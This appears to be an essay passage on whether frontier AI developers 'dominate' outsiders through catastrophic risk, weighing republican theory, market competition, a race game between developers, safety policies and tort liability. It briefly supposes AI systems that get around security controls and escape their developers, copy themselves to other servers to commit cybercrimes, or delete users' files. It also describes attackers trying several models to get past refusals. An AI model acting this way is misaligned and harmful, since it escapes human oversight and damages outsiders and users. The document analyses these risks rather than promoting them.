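Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that people may remain dominated after receiving monetary compensation, because the payment does not change the other party's power. They would rather give people a role in decisions about the risks they face, including the chance to object and to hold the decision-makers to account.

They do not say how large that role should be, which makes the Chandler case less clear. Arizona's voters had elected the government whose officials allowed the tests. If one vote among millions is enough control, the family already had it, but if everyone on the street needs a veto, no company could test a car anywhere. A republican needs something in between, such as a right to be heard before the tests begin and to challenge the permission afterwards. The same problem affects premise 3. Californians elect the legislature that left most safety decisions to developers,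 so saying they have no control is too simple. The premise is more secure for people abroad.

One objection is that the domination may come before the risk. Employers already have power over cleaners, so exposing them to infection at the office may be just one more use of that power. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a new risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of life, for example from a cleaner's hours to her health. The objection matters less for AI because most outsiders have no earlier relationship with the developer, so if it dominates them, it must do so through its power to endanger them.

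Another objection is that the account leaves out wrongs to children and animals. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, at some risk of causing cancer. This seems wrong, but Pettit's theory of republican freedom can't explain why, since it concerns relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that imposing a risk can be wrong for several reasons. Children make up more than a quarter of the people a global catastrophe would threaten, so domination can be at most part of what is wrong with imposing that risk.

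### Accidents and intentions

Domination requires a will, so a flood dominates nobody, and an AI catastrophe might seem more like a flood than a threat. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of someone who takes a seat on the Metro without knowing that it is another passenger's favourite. This interferes with the other passenger's plans but does her no injustice. Following Pettit's early work, Hamilton holds that interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A developer that releases a model to make money is not trying to worsen anyone's choices.

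The reply is that exposing people to a disaster can be intentional even when the disaster is not. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun does not fire, and you never find out. The friend may have hoped for an empty chamber but pulled the trigger deliberately. Similarly, a developer that releases a model knowing it could help someone build a weapon has chosen to expose people to an attack, though it has not chosen the attack itself. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, interprets the republican requirement to mean that a constraint must come from an intentional act, whatever the actor's attitude.

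In recent work, Pettit also includes the power to treat other people's interests with "negligent indifference" among the powers that can create domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm likewise classify the Chandler tests as negligent interference, because they think the company failed in a duty of care and so replaced a safe walk with a riskier one. The argument can therefore rest on a less extreme case than the friend with the gun.

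A harder problem is Pettit's requirement that a dominating agent know about its power. Suppose one developer tests its model and learns that it can help design a virus, while another releases an equally dangerous model without testing it. Only the first knows what its model can do, so only the first seems to dominate anyone. The requirement would then reward developers for not testing. The best answer is that the second developer knows it can release a powerful model that nobody has checked, and that this knowledge is relevant too. A company with no reason to suspect any danger would not count as dominating anyone, which is probably the right result.

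The theory also has to explain who dominates whom when a model escapes its developer's control. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and therefore cannot dominate. If they are right, only the company that chose to run the model could be dominating anyone. But Pettit, in explaining how groups can be agents, defines an agent as a system that can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An AI system that finds its own way around security controls may well meet this definition. If so, an escaped model could itself dominate people who could not control it.

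### Danger without a target

A slave's master knows him, and the slave can try to please the master. The developer does not know most outsiders, and none of them could make themselves safer by flattering it. Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon have argued that people can dominate each other only in a social setting where they take each other's conduct into account in deciding what to do. On this view, the developer does not dominate anyone who can act without taking its conduct into account.

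Maheshwari and Nyholm try to show that people at risk adapt their behaviour. Someone who fears attack may take taxis everywhere or stop going out, and residents of Chandler risked prison to keep self-driving cars away. These are real burdens, but people also pay for flood defences, and nobody thinks a river dominates them. Taking precautions is evidence that people are in danger, not that they have become servile.

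Bryan gives a better reply. Dominated people often pay close attention to whoever has power over them, but people can also be under a power they know nothing about. Learning of it would give them reason to act differently, but the power existed before they learned of it. An agent can also dominate people without singling them out. A king who could close every road in the country would dominate all his subjects, including those he had never heard of.

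The developer still differs from the king, who can give orders and reward obedience. A developer that can only raise everyone's risk cannot use that power to make anyone do anything. If this is domination, it lacks much of what makes slavery so degrading, so comparing outsiders to slaves is misleading. Outsiders can still object that someone else decides how much danger they live with.

### Threats that seem too remote

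Gerald Gaus objected to Pettit's theory by imagining a Soviet general who keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in Ukraine as a hobby during the 1990s. Gaus has no dealings with the general and does not know that he exists. At the end of the decade, the general gives up the missiles. Gaus accepts that he had been less secure than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that he had also been less free, or that he became freer when the missiles were gone.

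Bryan accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds absurd, that the general made people less free because only his good nature stopped him from firing. Bryan limits its scope by excluding natural accidents, constraints that do not affect anyone's standing as a citizen, and possibilities that would require a very different world, such as one with other laws of nature. None of these exclusions covers the general. Bryan then suggests using remote threats to diagnose weak institutions. If a hobbyist can keep nuclear missiles, states have failed to regulate weapons, track old stockpiles and enforce international law. Countries with good missile defences might be free of his power while others were not.

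Pettit adds that an agent does not dominate you if it might acquire the power to interfere with you but does not have it yet. Your concern about such an agent should depend on how likely it is to acquire that power. The general already has his missiles, but a start-up that might one day train a dangerous model does not yet have that kind of power. The argument from domination therefore applies only to developers that can expose people to grave danger now. Concern about other developers has to be based on how likely they are to become able to do so.

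Comparing a developer to the general also obscures an important difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each creates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing you.

| | Chance that the agent decides to act | Chance that the act then kills you |
|---|---|---|
| General firing missiles | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly certain |
| Developer releasing a model | Nearly certain | 1 in 10,000 |

The general's threat is remote because he will probably never act, whereas the developer acts all the time and only the harm is remote. Lovett and Pettit care most about whether an agent would succeed if it tried to interfere. The general would succeed, but the developer is not trying to kill you and would almost certainly fail if it did try. The developer therefore counts as dominating you only if exposing you to the risk is itself the interference. In that case, it succeeds every time it releases such a model,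 and the objection about remoteness no longer applies.

But the argument then depends much more on premise 2, because some exposures are too small to interfere with anything. At $12 million per life, a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is equivalent to a loss of $1,200, which is hardly trivial, but a one-in-a-billion chance surely is. The republican needs a cut-off somewhere between these, and the definition of domination does not provide one. Bryan's diagnostic approach makes the need for a cut-off more pressing, since it can detect a defect in the world's institutions without showing whether repairing it is worthwhile.

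It may also detect too many defects. Paul Sagar points out that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, could harm people everywhere by sharply raising prices whenever it liked. He thinks it implausible that this mere possibility makes the whole world unfree. Bryan again accepts the conclusion, adds Google and other multinationals to the list, and calls for global rules to restrain them. This position is consistent, but it makes domination by an AI developer less remarkable. Bryan also admits that such extensive protections would leave citizens with fewer choices about how to govern themselves, which is also a loss by republican standards.

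### Why drivers are different

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes philosophers' worry about "cheap domination". If a theory finds domination everywhere, domination becomes an unavoidable part of social life and there is little point in complaining about it. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year, and pedestrians do not choose who drives past, so if imposing a risk is enough for domination, every driver dominates every pedestrian. Maheshwari and Nyholm acknowledge that, on that view, even people throwing a frisbee in a park would dominate the people they might hit.

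They suggest that ordinary driving may involve some domination, but that its benefits often outweigh this. This fits badly with their earlier claim that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. It also weakens the case against developers. If the usefulness of cars can excuse the domination of pedestrians, the usefulness of AI might excuse the domination of outsiders, and the republican would have to return to cost-benefit analysis.

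One alternative is that drivers impose risks on each other and share the gains. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. But reciprocity alone does not prevent domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that two drunk drivers who endanger each other also dominate each other, even though neither has more power.

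The better explanation is that ordinary drivers do not decide for themselves how much danger to impose. The law sets speed limits, requires licences and bans drunk driving, the police enforce these rules, and citizens can change them. A driver could still deliberately swerve onto the pavement, but would face prison. Like the mugger in Laborde's well-governed city, such a driver cannot count on the law's support, whereas a developer that lawfully releases a risky model can, at least until something goes wrong.

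This explanation narrows the original argument. An actor that imposes a risk on people dominates them only if it also sets the level of risk and is not under their control. A developer therefore dominates outsiders to the extent that public rules let it decide the level of danger. European law leaves developers less discretion than California's does. The argument is also compatible with considerable danger, because citizens who control the level of risk might choose a higher one than a cautious developer would have chosen alone.

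### How far republican writing on AI reaches

Most republican work on AI concerns different powers. Hamilton writes about advertising and social media. He gives the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. Nobody interferes with the man, but like a slave he changes his behaviour to avoid interference. Hamilton's more serious examples include platforms' ability to alter users' moods and political beliefs by changing what they see. He also mentions that OpenAI blocked Victor Miller from using ChatGPT after Miller made a chatbot that was running for mayor. That case fits the standard definition of domination far more easily than a catastrophe would, because OpenAI acted deliberately against a particular person.

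In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) examines AI systems in healthcare, finance, courts and public administration. Citizens depend on these services for their basic liberties, but often cannot find out how a system reached its decision or challenge the result. Maas argues that people need "participation teeth", meaning legal rights that force developers and users of AI to take account of their views. Explanations alone are not enough, because a dictator could explain exactly when and why he will interfere with his subjects, and they would still have no control over him. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) traces the problem to developers' decision-making power, the opacity of the technology, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken everyone else.

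None of this work establishes that exposing outsiders to catastrophic risk dominates them. Hamilton's users and Maas's patients depend on a system that affects their lives directly, and someone can change what it does to them. An outsider may never encounter the model, and the harm will probably never happen. Extending the argument from these users and patients to outsiders requires the two claims defended above, that exposure is itself interference and that people can be dominated without being targeted.

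Some of the reasoning carries over. Hamilton argues that users cannot escape a platform's influence by deleting their accounts, because other people's use of it still affects elections and laws. Outsiders are in a worse position because they have no account to delete. Maas's dictator is also relevant to disclosure laws. People can learn from a published safety framework how a developer intends to treat them, and this may help them organise or vote, but it does not give them control over the decision. If the domination argument succeeds, a duty to disclose can be only part of the remedy.

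### Four cases

The economist's test and the republican's test can now be compared directly. They agree about some developers and disagree about others.

| Case | Market failure? | Domination? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer ignores the harm it may do to outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| Developers leave shared safety research underfunded | Yes | No |
| A developer bears every cost and takes efficient care, but answers to nobody | No | Yes |
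| A fault harms only informed customers who can leave | No | No |

The developer in the earlier model of care ignores outsiders. The economist objects that it refused a precaution worth more than it cost, not that it was indifferent. The republican objects that the developer could make the decision alone. This objection depends on the danger being grave and on outsiders lacking control, but not on whether the precaution was worth its cost.

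In the earlier research case, a safety method would benefit five developers, but none will pay for it alone. Everyone loses a possible gain, but a company does not acquire power over people by declining to fund research. This conclusion depends on Pettit and Lovett's view that only agents can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival tradition in which social structures or market forces can dominate too. It goes back to 19th-century labour movements and includes one reading of Marx. On this view, a company that must do whatever is most profitable or go out of business is itself under a kind of domination, and so perhaps are the people its products endanger. Pettit and Lovett would say that such pressures only help some agents to dominate others.

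Even on their view, a republican may have reason to fund the research. Pettit argues that people can complain to the state about a lack of protection even when nobody has wronged them, because the state can put it right. If the new method would stop criminals from using models to attack hospitals, the state should consider paying for it. But its reason would then be the criminals' power over patients, not the developers' failure to share the cost of the research.

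A careful developer that answers to nobody is like the kind master. Suppose its founders, out of conscience, pay outsiders in full for the risk and buy every precaution that is worth its cost. If they have estimated the risk correctly, the economist has no market failure to correct. But the founders could stop paying tomorrow, or decide that a larger risk was worth a larger payment, and outsiders could do nothing about it. The republican's verdict that outsiders are dominated therefore depends on rejecting Carter's view that only the probability of interference matters.

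It also matters why the developer pays. If a court can compel payment, the developer no longer acts with complete impunity. Whether any domination remains depends on what the court controls. If the court can only award damages, a developer that can afford them is still free to choose the level of danger, whereas a court that can order the developer to stop takes away part of that choice.

In the last case, a programming assistant occasionally deletes its users' files. The customers know about the fault, pay less because of it, and can move to a rival in an afternoon. The price reflects the harm, so there is no externality, and the customers are no more at the company's mercy than the swimmer is at the coach's. These conclusions depend on every part of the description. If the company hides the fault, buyers can no longer judge what they are paying for, and the market fails. If moving would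 take a year, or every rival has the same fault, the customers become dependent on the company. If the deleted files include a hospital's patient records, the harm falls on patients who never chose the assistant and may not know the hospital uses it.

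## Whether competition between developers protects citizens

The customers of the faulty programming assistant needed no regulator, because they knew about the fault and could switch to another developer. Frontier developers compete hard for customers like these, and some defenders of markets think that competition makes most safety rules unnecessary. They argue on economic grounds that buyers reward safer products, and on republican grounds that a company has no power over people who can easily leave it.

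### Safety as a selling point

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let rival carmakers copy the design. The industry believed that safety did not sell, but Arbel (2026) says in *Catalytic Regulation* that Volvo benefited from its decision and that it became one of the world's most recognised car brands. Federal law did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968. Volvo estimates that seat belts have saved more than a million lives.

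The industry had some evidence for its belief. In 1956 Ford had advertised safety and offered seat belts for an extra $9, with little commercial success. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Buyers sometimes reward safety, but a company cannot count on them to do so.

Many AI buyers have good reason to want reliable models. Models sometimes present invented claims as facts, which makes banks reluctant to use them for important work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a developer that solved this problem to gain a large advantage over its rivals, so developers work on it without a legal duty.

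In economists' models of such markets, competition does not always produce the right amount of safety. When customers can easily swap one product for another, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. Companies whose products differ a great deal behave more like monopolists and may spend too little. A company's reputation can make up for what buyers do not know about its product, but Trout reports that this works less well as competition increases. Still, when customers themselves are at risk, market pressure gives companies some of the incentive for safety that courts would otherwise have to provide.

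### The power to leave

The republican argument comes from the political theorist Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017), which accepts Pettit's account of freedom but disagrees with most republicans about how to protect it. They tend to rely on voice, meaning votes, appeals, unions and other ways of complaining to the powerful, whereas Taylor prefers exit, the ability to leave without losing too much.

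He returns to the drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet. If many people offered to look after keys, at various prices, and the drinker could dismiss any of them, he would hardly need to give instructions, because an unreliable key-holder would lose the drinker's business. Exit can also strengthen voice, since people listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who can leave.

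Taylor's main example of a labour market with little competition is Butte, Montana, which the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated for decades. When there is only one employer, workers have to put up with whatever its managers decide, including low pay and dangerous conditions. In a perfectly competitive market, an employer who mistreated workers would lose them to another firm, and a seller who overcharged would lose its customers. Neither could interfere with people at will or escape the consequences. Taylor therefore thinks republicans should value competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law.

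He is wary of regulation because officials who supervise private relationships need discretion, and they may use it for their own ends. He would rather have the state break up monopolies and give people the means to leave, such as relocation vouchers or a basic income. He also warns that giving only some people an exit can make the others worse off. A large bank might switch AI developers easily, while a small clinic that has built its records system around one model cannot. When the bank leaves, the clinic loses an ally whose complaints the developer had to take seriously.

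There are so few frontier developers that the market is far from Taylor's ideal. But a customer who dislikes one developer has other options, and public policy could make switching easier. Taylor's argument gives republicans good reason to try competition before regulation as a way to protect customers.

### People with no supplier to leave

Both arguments depend on who gets hurt. Trout distinguishes product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. An AI coding agent causes a product accident if it introduces a bug and shuts down the systems of the business using it. An example of a non-product accident is a model copying itself to other servers during testing and committing serious cybercrimes. Such a model may not have any customers yet, so nobody can punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

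Volvo's seat belt protected the people inside the car, so buyers were paying for their own safety and their families'. We can infer little from the belt's success about whether they would have paid to protect pedestrians. AI customers, such as the hospital choosing between models, have little commercial reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

Taylor's argument has the same limit. He claims that competition secures non-domination "in the context of economic exchange", and an outsider has exchanged nothing with the developer. Elsewhere in the book he suggests that citizens can discipline a badly run city by moving to another, but moving does not protect them from an engineered pandemic or an attack on the international banking system.

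Taylor makes exceptions for people who cannot use exit. One of his examples is farmworkers who are in California illegally and too afraid of deportation to seek the state's help in leaving an abusive employer. He accepts that such people may need voice instead, through a union or regulation, despite its dangers. Billions of outsiders cannot use exit either, so his theory gives them a claim to some say over developers, though he would want officials to have as little discretion as possible in providing it.

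Customers and employees could leave a careless developer on the outsiders' behalf. Some shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, and some customers might pay extra for an AI model that is safer for strangers. But, as with the payments in Coase's bargain, each customer would do better to let the others pay. Employees may have more influence. Arbel observes that developers compete fiercely for talented researchers, who could refuse to work for a careless company. That would give outsiders some protection, but only if enough researchers shared their concerns and acted on them.

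Easy exit also helps attackers, because they can take a request to another model if the first refuses it. Suppose each developer's model refuses a certain dangerous request 90% of the time, and the refusals are independent. An attacker who tries one model has a 10% chance of getting help, and one who tries five has a 41% chance. Real refusals are probably not independent, but an attacker with a choice of models can look for the weakest safeguards. Adding suppliers, which is Taylor's remedy for domination of customers, can therefore make outsiders less safe.

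### A race between two developers

Competition may also make each developer more or less careful, and economic theory does not settle which. In the simplest models, a company that has to pay for the harm it does to third parties takes the right amount of care however many rivals it has. According to Trout, competition can reduce care when safety research is expensive to start and easy to copy, or when other research brings a better return. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries did more to control pollution, but later work contradicted this.

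Trout thinks AI developers do get a better return from other research. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its 2024 revenue, which made sense only if they expected it to capture a very large market. Several of its rivals were also start-ups losing money quickly. The managers of such a company have more reason to fear falling behind this year than a rare disaster at some unknown date.

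A simple game with invented figures shows how competition can affect developers' decisions. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion. If they work at the same pace, each earns $50 billion. If one is hasty and the other careful, the hasty one earns $80 billion and the careful one $20 billion. Each hasty developer adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $100 billion and outsiders $2 trillion. The disaster would hurt a careful developer too, because the public might turn against the whole industry, as many people turned against nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

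If only A is hasty, A expects to earn $80 billion but has a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, which leaves an expected $75 billion. B faces the same risk and expects to earn $20 billion, which leaves $15 billion. If both are hasty, the chance of disaster is 10%, and each expects $50 billion minus $10 billion, or $40 billion. The table gives the expected results in billions of dollars.

| | A | B | Outsiders |
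|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A hasty, B careful | 75 | 15 | −100 |
| A careful, B hasty | 15 | 75 | −100 |
| Both hasty | 40 | 40 | −200 |

A does better by being hasty whatever B does, getting 75 instead of 50 if B is careful and 40 instead of 15 if B is hasty. B faces the same choice, so both are hasty and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

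Both developers would gain from an agreement to be careful, if they could enforce it. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 25 immediately. Suppose they expect to play the game repeatedly, and each would respond to a breach by being hasty in every later round. The developer that broke the agreement would then lose 10 in each of those rounds. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least five in seven, or about 71%. Each developer must also be able to tell whether the other is being careful.

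After Three Mile Island, according to Arbel, the nuclear industry created its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to instil safety norms before regulators had codified them. Nuclear plants run for decades, so their operators could expect to keep dealing with one another, which gave them a reason to cooperate. AI developers who think that the first company to build a sufficiently advanced system will win everything have much less reason to keep a safety agreement with their rivals.

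Now suppose that a disaster costs the developers nothing, perhaps because nobody can trace it to them. Each gets 50 if both are careful or both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Haste is still the better choice whatever the other developer does. But the developers do as well when both are hasty as when both are careful, so they have no reason to make an agreement. Outsiders still expect to lose $200 billion.

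Most real cases lie between these two versions. Suppose that in the first version, being careful also cost each developer $15 billion in delayed sales. Both would then reject an agreement to be careful, because it would save each of them only $10 billion, even though it would save outsiders $200 billion. Developers will agree to the precautions that are worth the cost to them, and outsiders benefit only when they need those same precautions.

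A bad enough disaster would change the result. A developer that expected a disaster to cost it more than $600 billion would be careful whatever its rival did, because 5% of that loss is more than the $30 billion it gains from haste. Trout explains that even executives who believe AI could kill everyone, including them, do not slow down on their own because many also believe that whoever wins the race will decide the future of humanity, which makes the prize seem enormous too.

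### How company promises changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, is a good test of the game because every version is public. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause development.

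Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment in February 2026. The old policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company said the change was "driven by a collective action problem" and argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

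The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An appendix describes two situations in which it would delay a highly capable model if necessary. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk, and it has not yet matched their precautions. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to a delay when a competitor is both close behind and careless.

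This is close to the game's prediction but somewhat more generous. A purely self-interested developer would be hasty even against a careful rival, to get 75 instead of 50. Anthropic promises to be careful if its rivals are, and refuses only when they are hasty and being careful would leave it with 15. The promise is weak because it depends on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are being careful. Anthropic also said in February that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and others carried on, so it weakened its commitment before anyone had forced it to.

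Some defenders of the new policy think critics exaggerate the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. A commenter discussing the piece on the online forum LessWrong objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Karnofsky may be right, but if Anthropic could always withdraw the promise, outsiders had less protection before February than they thought.

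The rewrite also added some safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and aims to have outside experts review them. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request such a review, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December, still includes the appendix on competitors. Anthropic covers its duties under California's SB 53 in separate documents, so most of the policy remains voluntary.

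In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing in which the company said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. At this threshold, version 3.0 recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. They include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports. The difference between the recommendation and these plans is a fair measure of how much protection Anthropic thinks it cannot promise while it has competitors.

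OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had already given it a similar freedom to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Arbel recalls that OpenAI also publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, then left the team with only 1% to 2%. Trout adds that the company later disbanded the team, and cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. None of this proves that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals might also prefer to spend its money on products, although Anthropic did give competition as its own reason.

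Independent ratings could make caution more profitable by showing customers which companies are safer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, graded seven developers in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced systems under control. Such grades may help buyers avoid the worst companies. They do less to protect people who aren't customers, because even a buyer who cared about catastrophic risk would have found no company with a good grade for preventing it.

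### Calls to slow down together

If the first version of the game describes the industry, developers should want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. Their public statements in 2026 fit this quite well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Amodei proposed legislation the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

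An executive risks little by calling for a slowdown, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. But Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can catch up.

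The delay probably gave outsiders very little extra time. In a response to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, a company would have to stop training for 14 to 21 days to postpone them by one day. The small effect is unsurprising because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals did not have to stop at all. The estimate leaves out any benefit from the security work done during the delay, and that benefit may be the better reason for delaying.

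The pause may also have cost Anthropic very little. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. In the game, a developer that is careful alone loses heavily, so investors should have sold. Perhaps they thought that a reputation for safety would attract customers, as it had for Volvo, or that a six-week delay was too short to matter. We cannot tell which from one day's share price, but the rise suggests that developers can afford some caution and may exaggerate when they say that competition leaves them no choice.

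A joint slowdown would do more for outsiders, but it could be illegal. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

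Whatever the merits of the case, the plaintiffs are customers, and their interests differ from those of outsiders. Antitrust law protects customers by forcing companies to compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement to slow down gives customers worse products for longer so that other people will be safer. Taylor wants aggressive antitrust enforcement because collusion takes away people's alternatives. He mentions the agreement by Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe not to recruit each other's engineers, which harmed the engineers and protected nobody. But strict enforcement could also prevent the one kind of agreement between developers that would help outsiders.

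### Relying on goodwill

The game has so far assumed that developers care only about money, but some clearly care about other things too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before its target date. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the work mostly benefits outsiders, and customers would hardly have noticed its absence.

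A little goodwill would change the result of the game. In the second version, where disasters cost the developers nothing, a developer that hurries gains an extra $30 billion and imposes $100 billion in expected losses on outsiders. A developer that valued each dollar lost by outsiders at more than 30 cents of its own money would be careful whatever its rival did. If both developers felt this way, outsiders would be safe without any law or agreement.

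If only one of them does, it earns 20 while its rival earns 80. It will then have less money to train its next model and will gradually lose the market to the company that cares less. This is essentially Anthropic's reason for refusing to pause alone, and it is a serious one. But every developer can also use it as an excuse by saying that the others are worse.

Even if goodwill made developers careful, a republican would compare them to the kind master. When Anthropic clarified its policy in April 2026, it said it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. That also leaves it free not to pause, and to start again whenever it likes. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and outsiders cannot control whether a developer remains willing.

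Developers might reply that competition has already taken this power away from them, since Taylor thinks a company in a perfectly competitive market dominates nobody because it has no discretion over its prices. But if a race forces developers to hurry, it removes their discretion to be careful and leaves outsiders in just as much danger. The evidence that Anthropic could delay its model without upsetting investors also counts against this reply. The more easily a developer can afford to be careful, the less an economist needs to worry that competition will prevent it, and the more clearly the developer is choosing the level of danger.

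An agreement among all the developers would not satisfy the republican either, even if they kept it. The developers could together renegotiate or abandon it without asking anyone else. Taylor objects to a similar arrangement in the Nordic countries, where strong unions and employers' associations keep labour markets flexible by restraining themselves. He thinks republicans should not have to depend on the restraint of powerful groups, even when they have good reason to expect it.

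## Whether liability and insurance protect citizens

Developers cannot abandon a court judgment as they can an agreement among themselves. Tort law, which deals with wrongs outside any contract, lets people injured by a developer sue it for compensation, even if they were never its customers. If every developer expected to pay for all the harm it caused, officials would not have to prescribe tests or security measures. Developers would choose their own precautions, and they know their systems better than officials do.

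Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it knows roughly how much damage a tonne does, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The risk added by an AI developer's decision is hard to estimate, so a tax would be difficult to set. But Weil expects that investigators will often be able to trace harm to a particular AI system, and victims can then sue.

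### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, claimants must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused them a foreseeable injury. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that developers owe this care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including outsiders. Courts decide what is reasonable partly by looking at industry practice. Breaking a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying one is not a complete defence.

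Suppose an AI company tests whether its new model can write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The owners would have to show that the company's containment was careless and that this worm damaged their machines. Their case is harder if a criminal used a released model to write the worm, because the developer can blame the criminal. Many courts now reject that defence if the misuse was foreseeable, and developers have publicly warned about such misuse. Other courts have protected gun manufacturers from similar claims, so the result may vary from state to state.

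OpenAI is already using these defences in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. One claimant is a complete outsider, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. She also has to answer a First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

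Under strict liability, claimants must prove that the developer caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Training frontier models might qualify, since few firms do it and the harm could be enormous, but judges rarely add new activities. They also tend not to apply the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. The law on defective products is also partly strict, but most courts that have considered the question have not treated stand-alone software as a product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

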